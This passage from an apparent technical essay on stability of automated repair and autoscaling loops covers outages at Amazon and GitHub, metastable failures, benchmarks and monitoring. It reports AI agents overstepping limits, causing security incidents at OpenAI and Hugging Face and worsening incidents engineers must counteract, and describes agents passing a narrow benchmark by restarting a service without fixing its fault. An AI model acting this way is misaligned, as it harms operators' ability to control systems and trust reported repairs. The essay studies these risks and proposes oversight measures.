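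For the shop, $V_1 = |x_1|$ and $V_2 = |x_2|$ don't work, because the database's coefficients add up to 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, which is more than 1. Dividing the database shortfall by 1.2, so that $V_2 = |x_2|/1.2$, makes the sums 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 for the web servers and 0.5 + 0.46 = 0.96 for the database. After retries raise the 0.55 to 0.65, the divisor would have to be above 1.3 for the database and below 1.25 for the web servers, which is impossible. For two components like these, a suitable divisor exists exactly when the gains multiply to less than 1.

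*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) trained neural networks to serve as the functions $V_i$. Such functions are only candidates until a separate tool verifies them, as *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) says of earlier neural work. Zhou and colleagues added this verification and also trained the controllers to meet the condition. In the same platoon tests, no variation grew from one vehicle to the next, and the largest factor was 0.993 at both amplitudes.

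The method also scales well. A platoon of 50 vehicles has 100 state variables, far more than the eight that whole-system verifiers have handled. But each check involves only one vehicle and the neighbors that affect it, and identical vehicles in equivalent positions can share a certificate. Training and verification for 50 vehicles took about 18 minutes with shared certificates, but exceeded the four-hour limit without them.

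Old certificates remain valid after an extension only if the old part of the system doesn't depend on the new one. A vehicle that joins the back of the platoon meets this condition because the vehicles ahead don't react to it. A new service that queries the shop's existing database doesn't meet it, because the queries add to the database's load. Most additions to a software system also affect existing components, all of which would need new checks.

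Delays between components are also manageable. In *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) require $V_i$ to satisfy the inequality only when $V_i$ isn't much smaller than its own recent values and those of its neighbors' functions. A component may therefore worsen for a while as old disturbances reach it. They verified simulated networks of 50 vehicles, drones or power inverters with delays of up to five steps. But only messages from neighbors are delayed. Each component measures its own state and acts immediately, so the result doesn't cover the slow server starts that cause many of an autoscaler's problems.

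All of these proofs require some knowledge of how the components behave. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that compositional methods usually require precise equations for the network, which are often unavailable. Some recent work uses measurements instead. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses noisy data from each component to construct a controller and a barrier function, then combines the results with a small-gain condition. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) needs only a finite set of data, but the components must be monotone, meaning a higher state now never leads to a lower one later. An autoscaler that overshoots isn't monotone, because a larger shortfall now produces a larger surplus at the next step.

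For discrete repairs, agents can share guarantees about their actions instead of sharing gains. Suppose a database has two copies, each of two agents can restart a different copy, and at least one copy must keep running. If each agent's shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent can ever restart its copy. If the second agent's shield guarantees that the second agent won't restart its copy, the first agent can safely restart its own.

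*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) generalizes this. A *contract* gives every agent an obligation, and each agent may rely on the others to meet theirs. Because this reasoning could be circular, an algorithm checks the whole contract at once. It works backward from the forbidden states, as for a single shield, and keeps only states in which every combination of allowed actions is safe. Each agent then receives its own list of allowed actions. The guarantee holds for any policies that choose from these lists, so the agents can keep learning. In three of the six test environments, no ordinary, separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule.

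The method needs a finite model that is exact for the safety rule, and the agents may change contracts only when a training episode restarts. A live cluster never restarts like this, so operators would have to wait for a state that the new contract also covers. The model must include every controller that can affect whether the safety rule holds, so a closed system like Microsoft's could not be part of such a contract.

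These certificates come from simulated vehicles, drones, small power grids and multi-agent test environments. For software clusters that combine learned and rule-based control, *Towards Scalable Federated Container Orchestration* (2026) says that formal stability guarantees "remain largely unexplored". The system it describes, CODECO, reduces the risk of oscillation in two ways. Its learned components only recommend changes, which other software enforces, and they are kept from acting on short timescales. The limit on timescales gives the faster loops time to settle between changes, but it doesn't limit how strongly the learned components react.

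## What outages show about the assumptions

Cloud providers often publish accounts of their major outages, which can be compared with the assumptions behind stability proofs. Several describe automatic recovery that prolonged a failure or spread it further. As far as the operators' accounts show, the automation in the incidents below followed hand-written rules, but a learned controller in its place would have faced the same delays, measurements and neighboring controllers.

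### Counting metastable failures

Bronson and colleagues called metastable failures "black swan events" because a system's past gives no sign of them. Brooker (2021), in a review on his blog, objected that their paper overstated its novelty, since people who work on control systems, health care and operations research know such failures well. Both can be right, because engineers may understand a type of failure well and still not see it coming in their own system.

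Bronson and colleagues used simplified examples from Facebook and gave no figures on how common metastable failures are. To find cases, Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for a temporary trigger, something that multiplied the work and kept the system down afterward, and typical emergency measures such as turning traffic away. They found 21 cases from 2011 to 2021, including four each from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and added one from inside Twitter. At least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a decade were metastable failures.

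| Feature | Share of the public cases |
|---|---|
| Triggered by an engineer's error or a hidden bug | about 45% |
| Triggered by a load spike | about 35% |
| More than one trigger | about 45% |
| Retries kept the failure going | over 50% |
| Operators restored service by shedding load | over 55% |

The outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most often between 4 and 10 hours.

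These percentages are rough. With 21 cases, reclassifying one moves a share by about five points, and Huang and colleagues marked several as only plausible because the descriptions were vague. Load shedding was also one of the signs they searched for, so its high share partly reflects how they chose the cases. A bigger limitation is that companies publish reports about serious failures but rarely about faults that automation fixed quietly. The sample therefore can't show how often automatic recovery helps or hurts, but it is better evidence about which assumptions can fail.

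### Why operators run in the vulnerable range

Huang and colleagues give a simple condition under which a metastable failure is impossible. Let $C$ be the system's normal capacity, and let $w$ be the largest factor by which its own feedback can worsen the balance between work and capacity. Then the system recovers from any temporary trigger if

$$\text{normal load} < \frac{C}{w}.$$

In the earlier retry queue, each request gets up to four attempts, so $w = 4$ and the limit is 2.5 requests per second. Staying below that limit would leave three quarters of the server's capacity idle. If clients can retry without limit, no load is safe.

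Caches, which keep copies of popular data so that most requests never reach the database, are a more extreme case. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests per second and a cache answers 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database. The requests time out, so the cache never refills. To rule this out, the operator would have to turn away 90% of the traffic or buy ten times as much database capacity to prepare for something that may never happen. Most operators accept the risk, but one database cluster in the survey ran at only 10% to 30% of its capacity and recovered by itself from a large load spike.

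Above the limit, recovery depends on the size and length of the trigger. Huang and colleagues tested this on a real database, MongoDB, running on three servers. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The experimenters briefly took processor capacity away from the main server:

| Processor capacity removed | Duration | Normal load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
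| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 per second while successful requests fell to 600. The database was still down when the experiment ended after 500 seconds.

Near this edge of the region of attraction, one extra second separated a brief slowdown from a lasting outage. The edge is probably less sharp than the table suggests, since each row shows a single run. An estimate of the region that is off by a few percent could therefore be dangerous, and a test under light load may miss the edge. A 2021 Azure outage happened after engineers deployed inefficient code on the Friday before a holiday weekend. Traffic was low, which may be why the deployment checks didn't catch the lost capacity. The system was overwhelmed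 when people came back to work.

The Twitter case raises a different problem, because load alone may not describe the system's state. During a test at peak load, waiting jobs filled memory. The software then spent more time clearing out old data, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level, but the success rate kept falling until they restarted the service. A model whose only variables are load and number of servers would have predicted recovery.

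### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's largest outage of 2025 began in the automation that manages network addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it lasted from 11:48 p.m. on October 19 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. Engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m., so about 12 of the 14.5 hours followed the repair.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a plan for which load balancers should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, install these plans. The copies run independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

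An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one installed. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow one had done its check long before, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other Enactor then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses and the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could install anything, so people had to repair it by hand.

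The check was valid only if little changed during the delay between checking and acting. Repeating the check as part of each update would have stopped the old plan. The design also treated the Enactors as independent, though they wrote to the same records and could delete each other's plans. Once the address was empty, the system was outside the automation's region of attraction.

A convergence proof like the ones Sun and colleagues wrote for Kubernetes controllers would probably have exposed this bug. Those proofs allow each step to take any finite time, so a proof that modeled several Enactors would have had to cover the case where one was very slow.

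The second failure started when DynamoDB came back. Amazon rents out virtual machines through a service called EC2, whose management software holds a temporary lease on each physical server. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for two and a half hours. The software now tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

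Suppose a manager can process 10 attempts per second, attempts expire after a minute, and 5,000 servers need leases at once. In the first minute, 600 succeed. The other 4,400 attempts expire, and new ones join the queue behind them. If the manager still works through the expired attempts, the new ones wait more than seven minutes and expire too, so the manager runs at full capacity without granting any more leases. If someone empties the queue and admits 600 attempts per minute, all the remaining servers have leases in under eight minutes.

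Amazon's engineers did roughly this at 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after DynamoDB recovered. They had no established procedure for the situation and tried several other measures first. After they limited incoming work and restarted some of the managers to clear the queues, restoring all the leases took a little over an hour. The lease system could evidently recover on its own from a few expired leases at a time, but not from this many.

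The third failure came from bad measurements. New virtual machines were starting again, but their network settings arrived late because of another backlog. A monitoring system put these machines into service before the settings arrived. Some of its health checks then failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were fine. The monitor removed load balancer nodes and machines from service, returned them when the next check passed, and removed them again. This flapping added to the monitor's load and delayed its checks. The delays set off an automatic failover, which removed more working capacity.

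As with the cluster manager that put its own workers to sleep, an action that is reasonable when one machine stops responding did harm when many stopped for the same reason. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 they turned off automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors.

Other repair loops in the region started jobs they couldn't finish. Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, replaces a machine when its credentials expire. During the outage, credentials expired but no replacements could start, so clusters got stuck in a "modifying" state in which they couldn't answer queries. Some were still unavailable almost 14 hours after the rest of the outage ended. The automation depended on a replacement always being available. A shield that worked backward from the bad states, as in the database upgrade example, would have blocked the first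 step of the replacement process whenever the last step was impossible.

Amazon switched off the DNS automation worldwide pending a fix. Two of the company's other planned changes resemble the guarantees described earlier, and neither requires anyone to predict the next trigger. One limits how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, which is close to a barrier condition on capacity. The other slows incoming work based on queue length, much like a server that rejects requests when 60 are already present.

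### GitHub, August and September 2026

On August 17, 2026, GitHub, where developers store and work on code, had an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, according to Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), a copy of GitHub's status report.

GitHub's August availability report (2026) describes an outage that began when traffic reached a new peak and a *sidecar*, a helper program that handles network traffic for the service next to it, hit its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaling policy measured the load on the service but not on the sidecar, so it added no capacity. Requests backed up, several load balancers reached their own limits, and logins failed across many products.

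This was a failure of measurement. A proof that the autoscaler keeps the service near its target utilization could still have been correct, because the overloaded part wasn't in the model. In *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy* (2026), Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, describes an even more awkward case. If a service's workers are all waiting for a slow database, the service can't take on more work even though its processors are nearly idle. An autoscaler that measures processor use might then remove servers. With a target of 60% and a reading of 30%, the Kubernetes formula would halve the number of servers.

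Retries then made the outage worse. Hochstein's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) quotes GitHub's finding that slow replies set off a hidden bug in the code editor VS Code. A failed request for a login token could produce many more requests, and traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests per second to 70,000–100,000. A disturbance bound based on normal traffic would have been too low by a factor of about ten. The outage itself was also producing the extra traffic, whereas input-to-state stability requires disturbances to come from outside the system.

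Even the outside demand was hard to bound. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that monthly commits (saved code changes) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. A bound set in April at 50% above the measured peak load could have been well below the new peak by August.

Engineers ended the outage by moving traffic to another data center, shutting down the load balancer software on the saturated machines, reducing retries and blocking token requests. They then let the blocked traffic back in gradually.

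It is hard to know how much traffic to block. On August 26 a burst of events overloaded a database behind GitHub Actions, the service that runs developers' automated jobs. Switching to a standby copy helped only briefly because the load itself was the problem. Engineers then throttled incoming work, but GitHub found that their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database. The retry queue has the same threshold effect. GitHub had no automatic throttle for this database and now plans to add one.

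On September 23, automatic recovery at GitHub reduced database capacity. Planned maintenance on a main database failed, so the automation promoted a replica to replace it. Several other replicas then couldn't resume copying data. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts on GitHub's Sept 23 incident*, infers that the new main database had to answer nearly all the requests that the replicas normally share. The errors lasted about three hours, and clearing the resulting backlog took until the next day. GitHub's public account is too short to show why the replicas failed, but a model in which failover swaps one machine for another and leaves capacity unchanged would clearly have been wrong here.

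Other automation failed in 2026 for simpler reasons. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, describes a Cloudflare cleanup job that treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' network addresses, a quarter of the total for that service. A fixed cap on withdrawals would have limited the damage even if nobody had foreseen the bug. In October a cable fault cut power to a Google data center in London and disrupted services for about six hours. Google traced this partly to power-control logic that didn't check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker.

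### Fixing the last failure

GitHub's list of repairs includes correcting the autoscaling policy and fixing the bug in VS Code. Hochstein accepts that such fixes are necessary but thinks engineers should also study how the parts interact. Every large system contains many defects at any time and still runs most of the time, so no single defect explains an outage. Hochstein also calls each autoscaling policy a custom control system that a team can check only by load testing. The claim about load testing seems too strong for a loop with a good model, but analyzing the model would not have revealed a sidecar that the model left out.

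A repair can also strengthen the feedback behind the failure. In a 2014 Amazon outage described by Huang and colleagues, storage servers kept contacting an overloaded locking service, then gave up and stopped serving data. Engineers concluded that the servers should have kept trying, and changed the design to allow unlimited retries. This left $w$ with no upper limit, which removed the safe range. Spotify's engineers responded to a retry storm by logging more detail about failed requests. In a later overload, the extra logging made each retry use more resources.

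Reducing $w$ avoids both problems, because it helps whatever the next trigger is. GitHub is introducing *retry budgets*, which limit how many retries one service may send to another. If retries can add at most 10% to the traffic, $w = 1.1$ and the safe range extends to about 91% of capacity. For the retry queue, the limit would rise from 2.5 to 9.1 requests per second, slightly below its normal load of 9.5. GitHub's budgets apply between its own services, so a server still needs a way to reject excess traffic from a faulty program on someone's laptop.

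### Agents as first responders

In most of these incidents, people took hours to diagnose the problem and find a measure that worked. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should attempt this work before people do. Companies limit the number of alarms to avoid waking engineers. An agent could investigate thousands of small irregularities, fix what it can, and page a person only when a problem is new, after collecting the evidence. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer approves or rejects.

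Some teams already work partly this way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software tests and releases break. In one example, about 44 tests had stopped running, and the agent traced this to a setting someone had switched on that morning. This is a company's account of its own product, and a wrong diagnosis usually does less harm in a test system than in a live service.

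Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will succeed in many cases but eventually fail badly on an incident they can't solve, making it worse by trying. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to understand. The engineers who take over will have to make sense of the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may also have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

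Hochstein cites, among other evidence, an OpenAI talk about agents that caused security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents pursued their tasks in ways that no human colleague would consider reasonable. These incidents are evidence that agents can surprise their operators, but they don't show how often the agents' repairs fail.

The Amazon outage offers evidence both for and against automated remediation. Engineers needed almost two hours to start throttling the lease system, and an agent that recognized the pattern might have done it in minutes. But the connection errors ended only when people switched off automation that was removing healthy machines. That automation followed fixed rules and had an off switch. An agent with several ways to act would be harder to stop, unless all its actions pass through a single control point that an engineer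 can disable.

Requiring approval for each change would prevent some of the harm that Hochstein fears, but it would make repairs depend on the approval system too. The August 17 outage disrupted GitHub's pull requests, which developers usually use to propose and approve code changes. A repair agent that worked through pull requests would have been least able to act when GitHub itself was failing. Similarly, some of the internal tools used by Amazon's engineers stopped working until the engineers put temporary fixes in place.

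Tane suggests that teams start by giving an agent read-only access and their noisiest alert, then spend two weeks counting how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a sensible test of whether the agent can dismiss false alarms. But the noisiest alert is usually the most harmless, so a perfect score would be almost no evidence of how the agent would handle the rare incident that worries Hochstein.

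Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked November 2026 outages at several US banks and in a National Security Agency communications system to botched security patches. AI models were finding flaws faster than staff could test the fixes. The harm came from hurried changes, not from a repair loop reacting to its own effects.

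Tane and Hochstein disagree most about when the agent should hand over to an engineer. Under Tane's rule, the engineer is the fallback but, unlike the fallback in a Simplex design, takes over only when the agent can't work out the problem. By then, the system may be beyond easy recovery. A safer rule would depend on the system's state. For example, the software could page an engineer and block the agent's further actions whenever the queue passes a fixed length, however confident the agent is in its next repair.

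Even an early page can reach an engineer too late. In the MongoDB experiment, the database was still recoverable after nine seconds but not after ten, and no engineer can read an alert that quickly. When a system can become unrecoverable this fast, the first fallback has to be an automatic limit on traffic, which can keep the system recoverable until a person arrives.

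## Testing and monitoring a learned loop in production

A team relying on load testing alone to find an edge as sharp as MongoDB's would have to try every combination of load, timeout, retry limit and queue length on real servers, which would cost far too much. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper procedure that they have begun to use on services at Amazon Web Services. It searches the settings with quick, crude models, then checks the ones that look dangerous with slower, more realistic tests.

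### From a model to a load test

Their example is a server that handles 10 requests per second and holds up to 150 in its queue. Clients send 5 requests per second, wait up to five seconds for each answer and retry up to five times. The server normally uses half its capacity, but if every attempt times out, the load rises from 5 to 30 attempts per second.

| Stage | Time needed | Result for the example |
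|---|---|---|
| Plot of the queue's likely movement | Milliseconds | Retries tend to take over beyond about 40 queued requests and 30 waiting to retry |
| Markov chain calculations | Seconds to minutes | After a surge, a queue limit of 150 probably prevents recovery and a limit of 35 allows it |
| Simulation | Minutes | Both predictions held |
| Emulation | Hours | The failure at 150 happened again, with more retries |
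| Load test | Hours or more | For a real service, engineers try one combination that the earlier stages predict will fail |

In the simulation, clients sent 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. With a queue limit of 150, the server was still overloaded half an hour later. Clients give up before their answers arrive because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, compared with about 3.5 seconds for a full queue of 35.

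The emulator runs on real cloud machines with production communication software, but the service sleeps for as long as real work would take instead of doing the work. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues were still looking for the cause. A team that took a bound on retries from the simulator would have needed to add a margin of at least 20%.

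The Markov chain is least accurate in the most dangerous conditions, because it replaces individual timers with random events that have the same average effect, and the resulting error grows as retries multiply. The chain is still useful for choosing experiments, since a few dozen simulations can check the results of many thousands of chain calculations. But Isaacs and colleagues consider the load test by far the most credible stage, and think the others have little practical value until a test of the real service confirms them.

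This pipeline contains no repair agent, so a team with a learned loop has to add its policy to the simulator. This is easy if the policy is a small neural network. But a language model that takes 20 seconds per answer would need almost seven days to get through 1,000 simulated incidents with 30 decisions each, unless the team runs many copies at once.

### Fault injection and staged release

A load test changes only the traffic, whereas in fault injection engineers deliberately break parts of a running system. For a certified loop, the most useful faults are those that violate the proof's assumptions. Engineers might delay every reading by 30 seconds, crash a new server while it boots, or report success for a restart that never happened. Random crashes would rarely produce these conditions. Zhao and colleagues warn that real incidents, unlike injected ones, may develop gradually, overlap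 or begin outside the system.

The next step is usually *shadow mode*, in which the agent sees live incidents but software records its proposals without carrying them out. Engineers can use this to find bad diagnoses, but not to learn how the system would have responded to the agent's repairs, because the later measurements come from a system that someone else repaired.

A *canary* release then gives the agent control of a small part of the live system. According to Zhao and colleagues, only a controlled comparison in production that counts side effects as well as recoveries can show that a system improves outcomes. They found one such result in the literature they reviewed. It covered fifteen months of Narya, a system that tries to prevent predicted virtual machine failures by choosing from a small set of actions. Neither of the two language-model systems with write access had comparable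 evidence.

A successful canary can miss an instability that appears only at full scale. In the earlier example of the web and database autoscalers, the combined loop became unstable when the product of the two gains reached 1.04. If only 5% of the web servers run a new policy, their shortfalls affect the database about one twentieth as much as in a full release. The product for the loop through the new policy is then about 0.05, so the canary looks safe even if the full release would be unstable. A team can partly correct for this by enlarging the release in steps and measuring the gain at each step.

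### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose an agent carries out 300 repairs in tests and none does harm. If each repair has a probability $p$ of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The harm rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For larger numbers of clean runs $n$, this upper limit is close to $3/n$. At ten repairs a day, a 1% rate still means one harmful repair every ten days on average. The team would need about 11,000 clean runs to show that the agent does harm less than once a year.

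Independence is doubtful because test suites repeat the same faults. If the 300 runs consist of ten faults with 30 repetitions each, and the agent always handles the same fault in the same way, the team has made only ten observations. From ten clean observations, the team can conclude only that the harm rate is below 26%. Repairs in production aren't independent either, since an agent that misunderstands an outage may make a dozen harmful changes within an hour.

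The calculation also assumes that production resembles the tests. Suppose the tests include no overloads, but 5% of real incidents happen during an overload, when 30% of the agent's repairs do harm. If the agent is harmless otherwise, it will pass all 300 tests but have a harm rate of 1.5% in production.

A passing result is even weaker evidence when a team keeps revising and retesting its agent. Suppose the team stops once a version completes 300 runs without causing harm, but every version has a true harm rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 63%. The team should keep a final set of tests that it hasn't used for revisions.

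### Error margins from past data

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. Suppose a model predicts the shop's capacity shortfall at the next check, and the team has recorded 299 prediction errors. The team sorts them by size and takes the 297th smallest as its margin, $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the next error is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the 300 errors are equally likely. Then the next error stays within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 297/300, or 99%, whatever distribution the errors follow.

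Conformal prediction can supply a statistical version of the model-error bound that Wei and colleagues leave to others. However, at one check every 15 seconds, a 1% miss rate allows about 58 misses a day. The team could instead record the largest error in each of 99 past incidents and use the maximum as its margin. That margin has a 99% chance of covering every check in the next incident, but many services would need years to collect 99 comparable incidents.

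The 99% is also an average over all conditions. If surges make up 1% of the checks, a margin could hold at every ordinary check and fail at every check during a surge. Exchangeability fails when the team retrains its policy, because the new policy takes the system to different states. Some versions of the method widen the margin after each miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even when the workload changes. But they react only after a miss, and the first few misses may be enough to start a metastable failure.

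### Repair benchmarks in 2026

*E2E-REME* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces MicroRemed, a benchmark that tests whether language models can repair running applications. It starts an application made of many small services and injects seven kinds of fault, including full memory, network delay and wrong configuration. The model receives a report naming the faulty service and the fault type, then writes a repair script, which the benchmark runs. There are 23 easy, 49 medium and 80 hard cases.

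E2E-REME is a model with 8 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues trained for this task. The table compares its success rates with the best result from any of nine general-purpose models at each level:

| Application | E2E-REME: easy | Medium | Hard | Best general model: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-Ticket | 83% | 78% | 71% | 48% | 35% | 34% |
| Online-Boutique | 96% | 90% | 79% | 43% | 44% | 39% |
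| Simple-Micro | 91% | 88% | 72% | 48% | 45% | 44% |

The comparison mainly shows the value of training on the benchmark, since E2E-REME was trained on MicroRemed and the general models were not. On Online-Boutique's easy cases, its base model succeeded 30% of the time. Imitating successful repairs raised this to 35%, and trial and error on the benchmark raised it to 87%. The general models also date from 2025, and newer agents do much better on other repair benchmarks, as Devin Oncall's perfect score on SREGym-Lite suggests. The samples are also small. A score of 96% on the easy cases means 22 out of 23, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence.

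Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the agent's repairs did harm, but they did penalize unsafe actions during training. A successful repair earned 1 point, correct form and execution up to 0.1 each, and brief reasoning up to 0.5, while any unsafe action cost 2. Even a successful repair scored at most −0.3 if it was unsafe. Like any penalty in a reward, this discourages unsafe actions but doesn't rule them out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong action could break a cluster, and recommend separate checks and filters before full deployment. A benchmark can measure harm from repairs, as the evaluation of GuardedAct did by counting how many healthy services its repairs degraded.

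MicroRemed's success check is narrow. After a processor overload in one service, it measures only that service's processor use, so a script that sends the service's traffic elsewhere would pass even if it overloaded another service. The benchmark also restores the application before each new case, so it doesn't test repairs against the side effects of earlier ones.

Suppose a faulty release slowly fills a service's memory. A restart empties it and passes the check, but an hour later the memory is full again. An agent that restarts the service every hour has a 100% success rate over 24 repairs a day and never fixes the fault. Separate trials would also make the two backlog repairs look fine if each had enough time to work, even though the shop collapsed when the agent alternated between them. A test of closed-loop stability has to run the agent for many cycles without resetting the system,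 with several faults and the other controllers active.

ORCA-bench tests diagnosis instead of repair. Zhao and colleagues report that it has 1,079 graded on-call tasks on a live system, and that in up to 40% of cases agents named causes that did not exist. They also report that on OpenRCA 2.0, another diagnosis benchmark, agents named the right service 76% of the time but found the complete set of causes only 20.7% of the time. These figures suggest how an agent could repeatedly repair the right service for the wrong fault, though they don't measure how often repairs cause harm.

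### Autoscalers that learn from experience

Learned autoscaling has a longer record in production than language-model repair. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the main autoscaler for Google's internal computing. By 2020, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of the company's resource use. The autoscaler sets how much processor time and memory each job may use and how many copies of the job run. One of its two main methods runs many simple forecasting rules on a job's history and picks the one that would have worked best, with penalties for changing the limit or the rule.

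Jobs under Autopilot left 23% of their allowance unused, compared with 46% for jobs whose limits people set. A job that uses 54 units of memory on average would therefore reserve about 70 units instead of 100. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs that were severely affected by running out of memory by a factor of ten, even though less slack could easily have led to more crashes.

Several of its safeguards have counterparts in control theory, though none is a stability proof. Limits rise quickly and fall slowly, since the weight of old data halves every 12 hours for processor use and every 48 hours for memory. Users can set upper and lower bounds, and at first they had to opt in. Google's typical services also survive the loss of a single task, so an occasional mistake does little harm.

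Autopilot still interacts with other controllers. When it raises a job's limit, the cluster software may have to move less important tasks to other machines, where they can displace even less important tasks. Google reduced this cascade by cutting the number of priority levels.

Later work gave learned methods more to decide. Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Take it to the Limit*, predicted the peak use of whole machines at Google so the company could promise more capacity than the machines had. This raised usable processor capacity by 10–16% on machines that ran production work.

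*AWARE* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2023) tested a reinforcement-learning policy that directly set the number and size of servers, using 16 typical cloud workloads and recorded traffic on a five-node cluster. In its first 100 training episodes, the policy broke performance targets 56 times as often as Kubernetes' ordinary autoscalers did, and after 300 episodes it still broke them ten times as often. Moving a trained policy to a different application reduced its reward by 46% on average, and changing only the level of traffic reduced it by about 20%.

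AWARE first trains its policy on records while the ordinary autoscalers run the service. Once the policy reaches a set reward, it takes over and continues training on the live system. Starting this way reduced violations during training by a factor of 16.9. AWARE then monitors the average and variation of recent rewards, and restarts training if either passes a threshold. With this monitoring, a deployed policy's reward fell by less than 3.6%.

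However, the reward can stay the same when the system becomes overloaded. Qiu and colleagues' formula adds a score for meeting the response-time target to the use of processor and memory. Suppose the two parts have equal weight. If processor and memory use are each 60% and responses are on time, the reward is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If use of each rises to 80% and responses take 25% longer than the target, the reward is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the slowdown triggers no alarm.

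Retraining can also be the wrong response to an alarm, because by default AWARE retrains by experimenting on the live service, just when conditions have changed. Operators of critical services can instead keep the ordinary autoscalers in charge until retraining ends. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) lists delayed measurements and slow-starting servers among the reasons why offline training, limits on the controller and human oversight remain important.

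### Turning assumptions into alarms

A certificate gives a team more specific things to monitor than an average reward. Each assumption in the proof has a limit, and software can compare it with a measurement at every check. Here are limits from the earlier examples of the shop, whose loop corrects 80% of any shortfall every 15 seconds:

| Assumption | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Difference between the predicted and actual effect of an order | 5 units |
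| Delay | Time from a reading to the first reading that shows the response | 30 seconds |
| Disturbance | Change in demand since the last check | 4 units |
| Distance to the certified boundary | Queue length, if the fallback can recover from 500 and the queue can grow by 120 per check | 380 requests |
| Rate of actions | Checks between one change of repair and the next | At least 5 |

Warnings should start before the system reaches these limits, because the proof no longer applies once it exceeds one. The time left before reaching a limit is often more informative than the distance to it. For example, a queue of 260 requests that grows by 120 per check reaches a limit of 500 in 30 seconds, too soon for an engineer to help.

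Engineers can also use the Lyapunov function to test the loop without guessing what might go wrong. If the shortfall is 100, the loop should leave at most 20 by the next check, plus 5 for model error and 4 for new demand. A shortfall above 29 means at least one assumption has failed. The cause may be slow servers, orders that never arrived or a second controller that removes capacity.

This test can miss errors that offset each other. If servers do less work than expected while demand falls, the shortfall may look normal. This is a reason to also monitor demand and the effect of orders separately.

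Noise also causes false alarms. A 1% chance of a false alarm per check gives about 58 a day. Requiring three bad checks in a row makes false alarms very rare, as long as the noise is independent from check to check, but it delays real alarms by 30 seconds. That delay is acceptable for model drift but dangerous for a queue near its boundary.

None of these alarms covers a part of the system that nobody measures. In GitHub's August outage, the autoscaler didn't measure the overloaded sidecar, so an alarm based on the autoscaler's measurements could have failed to go off. The monitor should therefore include at least one measurement from the customer's side, such as the share of requests that succeed.

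### When the loop should stop

An alarm needs a rule for what happens next. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a learning loop with explicit stopping rules. The loop doesn't repair infrastructure. It tunes a classifier that identifies which stored data are personal, by trying out new prompts and rules. A controller moves the loop between five states:

- *Observing*, while it gathers data
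- *Maintaining*, while tuning goes well
- *Conserving*, when improvements slow down
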